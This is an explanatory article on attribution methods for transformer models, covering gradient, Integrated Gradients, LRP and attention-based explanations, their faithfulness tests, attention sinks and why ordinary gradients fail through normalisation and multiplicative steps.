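# Attribution methods for transformer models: how they work, how faithful they are, and whether they carry over to multimodal and new architectures

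## What does an attribution claim, and which parts of a transformer must it pass through?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, they assign each part of the input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The parts are usually words or word fragments in a text, and pixels or patches in an image. Developers use the scores to debug models, for instance to check whether a classifier recognises a ship by its hull or by the surrounding water. Most of the well-known methods date from 2013 to 2017 and came out of work on image classifiers. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models and many vision models, appeared in 2017, and some of its operations, most notably attention, had no counterpart in the image classifiers of the time.

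Suppose a classifier labels the review "The cast is fine but the plot is dull" as negative, and we want to know which words led to that label. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its embedding. It then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. An attribution explains one such score, the *target score*, which here would naturally be the logit for "negative". It might assign +3 to "dull", +0.5 to "but" and −1 to "fine", which would mean that "dull" raised the logit and "fine" lowered it. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) built this kind of classifier by training a single layer on top of the language model LLaMa 2-7b without changing the rest of the model, and it classified 93% of a set of held-out film reviews correctly.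 When a model generates text instead of classifying it, the target score is usually the logit of the next token.

Saying that "dull" contributed 3 compares the review with one in which "dull" is missing. Most networks have no input that means "missing", so the word needs a substitute, called the *baseline*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for vision models and an embedding of all zeros for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other options, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey mainly argue that every attribution depends on such choices, so its scores mean little unless the reader knows which choices were made.

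An attribution claim also covers only one output on one input, whereas finding out what a neuron represents requires many inputs. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in the small language model Phi-1.5 that becomes active on texts about cold places and winter sport by collecting the sentences that activated it most from a large set of Wikipedia summaries. An attribution also doesn't show whether the model is right. If the classifier calls a glowing review negative because of the word "dull" in "never dull", then a high score for "dull" is the correct attribution of a wrong answer.

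### Four formulas and one neuron

Write $f(x)$ for the target score as a function of the input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $x'$ for the baseline. *Leave-one-out* (LOO), also known as occlusion, replaces one feature by its baseline value and records the drop in the score:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_n)$$

This takes one extra run of the model for every feature. *Gradient×Input* takes a single backward pass. The gradient is the slope of the target score in the direction of feature $i$, and the method multiplies it by the feature's own value:

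$$\text{GI}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Integrated Gradients* (IG) uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the slope in the direction of feature $i$ at the point $x' + \alpha (x - x')$, which is the baseline when $\alpha$ is 0 and the input when $\alpha$ is 1. The score is then

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

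In practice a program approximates the integral with somewhere between 20 and 300 steps, each of which costs a backward pass.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works through the network one layer at a time. It places the target score at the output and passes it backwards. The amount that reaches a neuron is the neuron's *relevance*, and a *propagation rule* fixes how to divide that amount among the neuron's inputs. For a linear layer, in which neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$, the basic rule is the epsilon rule:

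$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji} x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the neuron's sum. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents a division by zero.

Now take a network that consists of one linear neuron, with weights 3 and −2, no bias, and inputs 2 and 1. Its output is 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. With a zero baseline all four methods give 6 to the first input and −2 to the second:

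- Leave-one-out: without the first input the output is −2, a drop of 6. Without the second it is 6, a drop of −2.
- Gradient×Input: the slopes are 3 and −2, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and −2.
- Integrated Gradients: the slopes are the same everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so averaging them changes nothing.
- LRP: the neuron starts with a relevance of 4. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first input gets 6/4 of that and the second gets −2/4.

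The methods agree only because the slope is constant. On a curved function, the slope at the input, the average slope along a path and the difference between two end points need not match. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out credits each input with 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Gradient×Input does the same. IG from a zero baseline gives each input one half. From the baseline (1, 0) it gives 0 and 1, because only the second input changes along that path. The epsilon rule covers weighted sums, so LRP needs another rule to handle a product of two inputs.

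The methods disagree differently on functions that level off. For example, if $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the slope is zero, so Gradient×Input gives 0, while leave-one-out and IG both give 1.

These figures are all calculated correctly and differ because they measure different things. On real models the differences are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

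### Properties one might ask for

One way to choose between methods is to write down what an attribution ought to satisfy. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the change they are supposed to explain:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this is what gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. IG satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along the line recovers the total change from one end to the other. For the product above, its scores sum to 1 from either baseline. Those of leave-one-out and Gradient×Input sum to 2.

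*Conservation* is the corresponding property inside the network: the total relevance stays the same from each layer to the one before it. Conservation therefore implies completeness, with the input relevances adding up to the target score $f(x)$ itself rather than to its difference from a baseline score. Bias terms complicate this sum. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output becomes 5, but the two inputs still account for 6 and −2, so the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. Achtibat and colleagues follow Bach's convention of treating a bias as one more neuron with its own relevance, which keeps the total the same.

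*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. IG has this property because derivatives depend only on the function. LRP works through the network's internal structure, so it does not guarantee this property. The introductory guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) lists LRP among the methods that do not take the requirement into account.

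These are all properties of formulas, and one can prove or refute them on paper. *Faithfulness*, which is whether an attribution reflects what the model used, is a separate matter. *Plausibility* is how well the attribution matches what a person would expect to matter. An attribution can easily have one without the other. Suppose the review classifier has learned that films by a certain director get bad reviews, and relies on the director's name. A faithful attribution will then highlight the name, which looks wrong to a reader, while an attribution that highlights "dull" will look convincing but be unfaithful.

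Achtibat and colleagues measured plausibility on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts with the correct answers marked. They counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. They concede that this assumes the model relies only on the marked words, which is not quite true.

### One transformer block

A transformer has a stack of blocks with the same layout between its embeddings and its logits. LLaMa 2-7b has 32 of them. Each block takes and returns one vector per token. Within each block, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer processes each token on its own. An attribution method that works backwards from the target score must pass through every step of every block.

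In the table, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $x_i$ is its vector on entering the block, and $n_i$ is that vector after normalisation. The weights $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed after training.

| Step | Formula | How the input enters |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding, additive | $x_i = e_i + p_i$ | Linear, with a fixed vector $p_i$ added |
| LayerNorm | $\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}} \, \gamma + \beta$ | **Divides** the input by a quantity computed from it |
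| RMSNorm | $\frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \varepsilon}} \, \gamma$ | **Divides** the input by a quantity computed from it |
| Queries, keys, values | $q_i = W_q n_i, \; k_i = W_k n_i, \; v_i = W_v n_i$ | Linear |
| Positional encoding, rotary | $q_i \to \Theta_i q_i, \; k_i \to \Theta_i k_i$ | Linear, with a fixed rotation $\Theta_i$ |
| Attention scores | $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ | **Multiplies** two input-dependent vectors |
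| Softmax | $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$ | **Divides** by a sum over all scores |
| Weighted sum | $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | **Multiplies** weights and values |
| Output projection and residual connection | $h_i = x_i + W_o o_i$ | Linear |
| Gated feed-forward layer | $W_3 \, (\text{SiLU}(W_1 n_i) \odot W_2 n_i)$ | **Multiplies** two input-dependent vectors |

Attention alone ignores word order, so a model needs a positional encoding. The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position to the embedding once, before the first block. LLaMA models instead rotate the queries and keys inside every block, by an angle that grows with the position. Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, using either LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, or the simpler RMSNorm. Doubling the incoming vector therefore barely changes the result, which makes ordinary gradients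 misleading at this step.

In the attention step, each token has a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of a token's query with each token's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors), scores how well the two match. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the result for the token is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Each block does this in several heads in parallel, and the output projection combines their results. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

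The residual connection adds the result to the vector that entered the block. After a second normalisation comes the feed-forward layer, and a second residual connection adds its output. Both sums are easy to attribute because each term keeps its own share. In older designs, the feed-forward layer is a linear step, a curve applied to each number separately, and another linear step. The gated version computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them number by number (the symbol $\odot$), so that one scales the other. SiLU is a smooth curve, $z / (1 + e^{-z})$, that takes one number and returns one number.

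A made-up example shows what the multiplications do. Suppose one head at the last position of the review attends to just two tokens, "plot" with a score of 0 and "dull" with a score of ln 3. Softmax gives them weights of 1/4 and 3/4. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 1 + 6 = 7, and "plot" supplies 1 of it. Replacing the embedding of "plot" with zeros gives the same contribution: its score stays at 0, its weight stays at 1/4, its value drops to 0, and the output falls to 6. But a transformer, unlike most networks, also allows a token to be left out, as Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. If "plot" is left out, "dull" takes the whole weight and the output rises to 8, so by this measure "plot" contributed −1. The value of "plot" adds to the output, but its presence takes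 weight away from a token with a larger value, and a single score for "plot" has to combine both effects.

Counting its two normalisations, a LLaMa-type block contains six steps that multiply or divide input-dependent quantities, so 32 blocks contain 192. At each step, as with the product $x_1 x_2$, an attribution method has to determine how much of the result belongs to each factor.

### Perturbation curves and ABPC

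Since nobody knows the true attribution for a large model, researchers usually test faithfulness by removing features and watching the target score. In this procedure, called pixel flipping because it was first used on images, they rank the features by attribution, replace the highest-ranked one with a baseline value, run the model, and record the target score. They then replace the second feature as well, and continue until they have replaced the whole input. The recorded scores, plotted against the number of features removed, form a *perturbation curve*. In the notation of *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), the curve is the sequence $f(x_{\{i_1, \dots, i_k\}})$ for $k = 1, 2, \dots$, where the subscript lists the features replaced so far.

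This order is called *most relevant first* (MoRF). If the attribution has found the features the model relies on, the curve drops steeply and the area under it is small. Removing features in the opposite order, *least relevant first* (LeRF), should keep the score high for a long time, so the area under the curve is large. LeRF removes features with negative attribution scores first. Brocki and Chung point out in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) that these features may be strong evidence against the predicted class, so removing them can raise the curve before it falls.

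Brocki and Chung combined the two curves by taking the area between them. Blücher and colleagues call essentially the same quantity symmetric relevance gain. A commoner name is *area between perturbation curves* (ABPC), and *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines it as the average gap over $K$ removal steps:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( s_{\text{LeRF}}(k) - s_{\text{MoRF}}(k) \right)$$

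where $s(k)$ is the target score after $k$ removals.

For the earlier linear neuron, with contributions 6 and −2, removing the larger contribution first takes the output from 4 to −2 and then to 0. Removing the smaller one first takes it from 4 to 6 and then to 0. The gap is 8 after the first removal and 0 after the second, so the ABPC is 4. An attribution that ranked the two inputs in the wrong order would score −4, and a random ranking would average 0.

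In published scores, too, higher is better, a value near zero is no better than a random order, and a negative value is worse than random. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents as text and image together, uses the measure this way. Achtibat and colleagues set a token's whole embedding to zero at each step. For LLaMa 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, they report −0.07 for a random order and −2.22 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

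ABPC is measured in the units of the target score, usually a logit, so scores are comparable only within one model, one dataset and one way of removing features. AttnLRP, a version of LRP, scores 10.93 on the Wikipedia task and 2.50 on film reviews, but this difference is not evidence that it works better on Wikipedia. To make scores from different settings easier to compare, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* also reports a normalised ABPC, computed after rescaling each curve to run between 0 and 1.

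## Can attention weights themselves serve as the explanation?

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution because the model computes them on every run. A program can use them to shade the words of a text or the patches of an image with no further calculation. Researchers drew such maps for the recurrent networks that preceded the transformer, and many presented them as explanations.

However, the weights leave out most of the transformer block. In the made-up head from the previous section, "dull" had three times the weight of "plot" but supplied six times as much of the output, because its value was also larger. Attention maps also omit the feed-forward layers. The weights have no sign, so a word that counts against the label "negative" can be shaded as darkly as one that counts for it. They also don't depend on the target score. The model computes its attention before any logit,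 so the same map would have to explain both the "negative" and "positive" scores.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs rather than transformers. These recurrent networks read a text once in each direction and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors for a classifier. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

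For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the τ for attention was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were near 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This fits their suspicion that the LSTM was lowering the agreement, because its vector for a word can carry information from every other word in the text.

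For the second test, they kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, they could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" with essentially no effect on the prediction. The main exception was hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few words are enough to decide the classification and moving attention away from them changed the output.

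Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test and objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, so there was no reason to think any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also does not refute the first, since attention may be one valid explanation among several.

They backed this up with four experiments:

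- They fixed all weights to be equal and retrained. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, hardly moved (0.964 to 0.960), so attention does little there and the dataset can't settle the question. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot from run to run, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those patients less remarkable.
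- They trained a whole second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search without affecting predictions.
- They handed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, equal weights 0.863, and the copying model's weights only 0.700. On a dataset about anaemia, though, the copying model's weights did just as well as the originals.

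The last experiment is good evidence that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but weaker evidence that a particular prediction depended on those words, which is what faithfulness requires. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their copying models should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the single faithful explanation.

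Attention did better than this might suggest when Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, tested it in transformers. They used BERT, a text model from 2018 whose tokens attend in both directions, and two related models. They removed tokens in order of importance and recorded what fraction they had removed when the prediction flipped. On news topics, this took 43% of tokens when ranked by the last layer's attention, 63% with Integrated Gradients, 64% with Gradient×Input and 67% in a random order. Attention beat both gradient methods on four of the five tasks and tied with Gradient×Input on the fifth. But the gradient methods were weak competitors, barely better than a random order on several of these tasks.

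### Attention rollout

Attention weights are harder to interpret when many layers are stacked, because a weight in layer 10 refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation between attention weights and scores from a form of leave-one-out was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

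Their remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over all heads. This gives a matrix $A$ whose row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ assigns to every token.
2. Correct for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix $I$. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again: $\hat{A} = (A + I)/2$.
3. Multiply the corrected matrices of all $L$ layers, with the last layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$.
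4. Read off the row of the token from which the model makes its prediction.

Take two layers and two tokens, "plot" and "dull", with these weights:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correction and the multiplication give

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & 0.27 \\ 0.31 & 0.69 \end{pmatrix}$$

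If the model predicts from the second position, the last layer's raw attention gives more weight to "plot" than to "dull" (0.6 to 0.4), while rollout gives more weight to "dull" (0.69 to 0.31). *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each rollout entry sums over all the paths between two tokens. The 0.31 for "plot" is 0.3 · 0.8 through the first position plus 0.7 · 0.1 through the second.

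Rollout raised the last-layer correlation in the verb model from 0.29 to 0.71. In a compact version of BERT trained on sentiment, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. One is the fixed half-and-half split, which does not account for the sizes of the two vectors being added. Like raw attention, rollout also leaves out values, feed-forward layers, sign and target.

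They also warned that rollout favours the earliest tokens in models that write text from left to right. For example, if there are two tokens and each divides its attention equally among the tokens visible to it, the first attends only to itself and the second splits its attention evenly between the two. After the residual correction, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own share in each layer. After 32 layers, the depth of LLaMa 2-7b, its share is 0.75³², about 0.0001, and rollout assigns the rest to the first token.

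Rollout remains in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer because it stays close to how the model routes information, but notes that it gives the same map whichever class has the highest logit. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it only to describe exchange through attention, which the method can support, and not to describe how the hidden vectors evolve.

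### Weighting attention by gradient and relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication and replaced the matrices. For each head they take the gradient $\nabla A$ of the target score with respect to every attention weight, and the relevance $R_A$ that a form of LRP assigns to that weight. They multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

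$$\bar{A} = I + \text{mean}_h \left( \nabla A \odot R_A \right)^+$$

The gradient makes the explanation depend on the target again, since it measures how much the target's score would rise with more attention to a token. Relevance is passed back from the output through the feed-forward layers and value vectors, so the explanation accounts for them too. For a photograph of two objects, rollout produces one map, while this method produces a separate map for each class. It also outperformed rollout in the paper's removal tests. Most of the gain came from the new weighting, since using only the block nearest the output, with no multiplication across layers, lowered performance only slightly.

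The method still does not show evidence against the target. Suppose that more attention to "fine" would lower the "negative" logit and that the weight on "fine" has positive relevance. The product of gradient and relevance is then negative, and the method sets it to zero, the same value it gives a word with no influence. The final scores also do not add up to the logit, so their size has no direct meaning.

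Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, went further and masked most heads before passing relevance back. They kept heads that tend to link words in one of four grammatical relations, such as subject and verb, and heads that nearly always attend to a fixed relative position. The method's scores on removal tests improved. However, they chose heads by grammar and word position, not by their effect on the target score. If a classifier relied on a director's name through some other kind of head, the mask would hide that reliance.

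### Weighing and decomposing the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose a more direct fix in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They write a head's output for token $i$ as $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output projection. They then measure the length of each term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone.

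This overturned an earlier reading of BERT by showing that the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, contributes little despite receiving very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. But lengths are never negative, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out would both receive high scores.

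*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the vectors themselves. It splits each token's vector into one part per input token and carries all the parts through every layer. Attention mixes the parts with the same weights it uses for the whole vectors. Normalisation divides each part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The method replaces the activation function in each feed-forward layer with a straight line through the origin that gives the right output at the current input. If the function turns 2 into 1.8, the slope is 0.9, and parts of 3 and −1 become 2.7 and −0.9. The method also divides the bias terms among the tokens and carries the parts through the classifier's layers, so each token gets a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class sum to its logit.

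DecompX therefore adds back the value vectors, the feed-forward layers, the target class and the evidence against that class. When BERT was given only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy on short film reviews fell by 2.6 percentage points. The drop was 7.3 points with the next-best vector-based method and 15.6 with the best gradient-based one. Modarressi and colleagues tested only BERT and a closely related model, on English classification tasks.

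DecompX still treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so it doesn't explain why they have the values they do. In the earlier example, it would credit "plot" with +1 but miss that "plot" also reduces the attention weight on "dull".

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an *attention sink*, a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions whatever the input's content. In language models the sink is often the first token. In vision transformers it can be a patch of plain background with an unusually large vector, which creates bright spots on the attention map in empty parts of the image.

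One common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add, and putting that weight on a token with a near-zero value vector barely changes the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists this among several explanations. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism can explain sinks in all models, because each component that produces the sink in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that still has sinks.

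Sinks also differ in what they do. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds within the same vision transformer. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero barely affects the model. Others have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token, and removing that contribution disturbs the model. The two kinds look alike on an attention map. Kobayashi's measure would filter out the first kind but not the second, so it might highlight a background patch that stores information from elsewhere in the image. Adding registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, moves most of the sink attention off the patches, but both kinds of sink reappear in the registers.

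Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the damage in ten vision-language models, which take images and text together. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its even share of attention and lay outside the object that the question was about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens per image took 66% of all attention to the image. The key vectors of these tokens point in the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. Zhang and colleagues removed that component from the keys and let the model recompute its attention. In the four models with strong sinks whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, the maps changed completely and the answers hardly at all:

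| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended image token lies on the object | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 97% |

This makes Jain and Wallace's point harder to dismiss. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to weights chosen separately for each text, but here the same rule applies to every image, and the model's own softmax produces the new weights. The cleaned maps are also more useful. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B zoom in on the most-attended region, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one.

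The same edit fails on Gemma-4. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens serve as sinks instead. Their values are of ordinary size and make up most of the attention output in those layers. Removing them changed the model's output substantially and did not make the map cleaner.

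## Why do ordinary gradients mislead in transformers, and can they be repaired?

In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests on BERT, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients (IG) were often barely better than a random order. On LLaMa 2-7b, SmoothGrad was worse than a random order. These methods did poorly even though gradients seem to avoid the main faults of attention maps. Gradients depend on the chosen target score, they have a sign, and the backward pass runs through every step of the model.

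Similar methods worked reasonably well on the image classifiers of the 2010s. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the difference to a few operations that transformers use and the older networks did not.

### What the scores add up to

Their analysis uses FullGrad, an extension of Gradient×Input that also multiplies each bias term $b_k$ in the network by its own gradient. Write $G(f)$ for the sum of all these scores:

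$$G(f) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

The attribution is complete if $G(f) = f(x)$. A linear layer $Wx + b$ meets this condition, because the inputs account for $Wx$ and the bias for $b$. So does ReLU, the activation function of most older image classifiers, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Convolutions and average pooling are linear too, as is batch normalisation after training, when it divides by a fixed number. Chains and sums of complete steps are also complete, so a classifier built from these parts meets the condition as a whole.

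$G(f)$ is also the rate at which the output grows when all inputs and biases are multiplied by a common factor $t$, measured at $t = 1$. If the output is proportional to $t$, this rate equals the output. But the product of two terms proportional to $t$ grows as $t^2$, so its rate is twice the output, and their ratio does not change with $t$, so its rate is zero.

Let $u$ and $v$ be two terms that depend on the input, with $G(u) = u$ and $G(v) = v$. The product rule of calculus gives

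$$G(uv) = v \, G(u) + u \, G(v) = 2uv$$

so the scores sum to twice the output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with single numbers. The input is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. The slope is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input gives 360. But setting the input to zero lowers the product by only 180. The gradient counts the input once through the query and once more through the key.

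For a quotient, the same calculation gives

$$G(u/v) = \frac{G(u)}{v} - \frac{u \, G(v)}{v^2} = \frac{u}{v} - \frac{u}{v} = 0$$

Whatever the numerator earns, the denominator takes away.

LayerNorm needs a separate derivation because its denominator contains the small stabilising constant $\varepsilon$, which does not grow with the input. Let $y_i$ be the $i$-th number after subtracting the mean, and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Multiplying the input by $t$ multiplies $y_i$ by $t$ and $\sigma^2$ by $t^2$. Differentiating at $t = 1$ gives

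$$G(\text{LN}_i) = \frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} - \frac{y_i \sigma^2}{(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}} = \text{LN}_i \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, the scores add up to about one hundred-thousandth of the output, and this sum approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to (1, −1) if we ignore $\varepsilon$. The first output is 1 for any pair whose first number is larger, so its gradient is zero and Gradient×Input gives both inputs a score of 0. If we instead treat the denominator as the constant 1, the first output becomes $x_1 - (x_1 + x_2)/2$, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The scores are then 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output, 1, as they should.

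In longer vectors the individual scores are not zero, but they still sum to zero and can have the wrong sign. For the input (3, 1, 2), the first output is about 1.22, and Gradient×Input gives scores of 0.61, 0.20 and −0.82. Treating the denominator as constant gives 2.45, −0.41 and −0.82. The second number lowers the first output by raising the mean, but the ordinary gradient gives it a positive score.

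Ordinary gradients can change the ranking of the tokens because their errors differ between paths. Scaling every score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a residual connection adds a vector carrying 3 units of the target score to the output of a gated layer, which carries another 3. Ordinary gradients pass back 3 units through the residual connection and 6 through the gated layer, before any normalisation. Normalisation then removes nearly all of the score that passes through it. After a dozen blocks, a token's score depends heavily on which path its information took.

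### Noise, flat regions and Integrated Gradients

Critics of gradients had usually blamed two other problems, one of which is noise. In a deep network, the slope at a single point can be a poor guide to the function around it. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(100x)$ stays within 0.1 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) name noise as a main reason why gradient estimates become unreliable in large models. SmoothGrad was a response to this instability, as Sarpong and Commey explain. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but this cannot help where the slope is zero throughout. For example, every noisy copy of (3, 1) in which the first number remains the larger has the same normalised output and a zero gradient.

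The other is saturation, where a function has levelled off, as in the earlier example of $\min(x, 1)$. Softmax produces flat regions of its own. Edin and colleagues consider a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the attention score of the first token moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. The same happens with the second token. Only lowering both scores changes anything. In general, if $s_k$ is the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is the slope of the target score with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the raw score $a_j$ is

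$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

This is close to zero whenever the tokens that share the attention would all affect the target in the same way. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined. It occurred on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

In principle, IG handles saturation because its path includes the part where the function was still rising. But its completeness is guaranteed only for the exact integral, and programs approximate that integral with a finite number of steps. This makes a large difference for LayerNorm. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first normalised output rises from 0 to 1 almost immediately and stays there. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, it has already reached 0.99 when the input is 2% of its full size, which is where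 a 50-step approximation takes its first gradient. The 50 steps recover about 0.03 of the total change of 1. Mehri and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed number of steps, the approximation goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

More steps would bring the sum closer to 1, but in this example each step would have to be much smaller than 0.003. Nearly all the credit would then come from inputs shrunk to below 2% of their original size, which are unlike anything the model handles in use.

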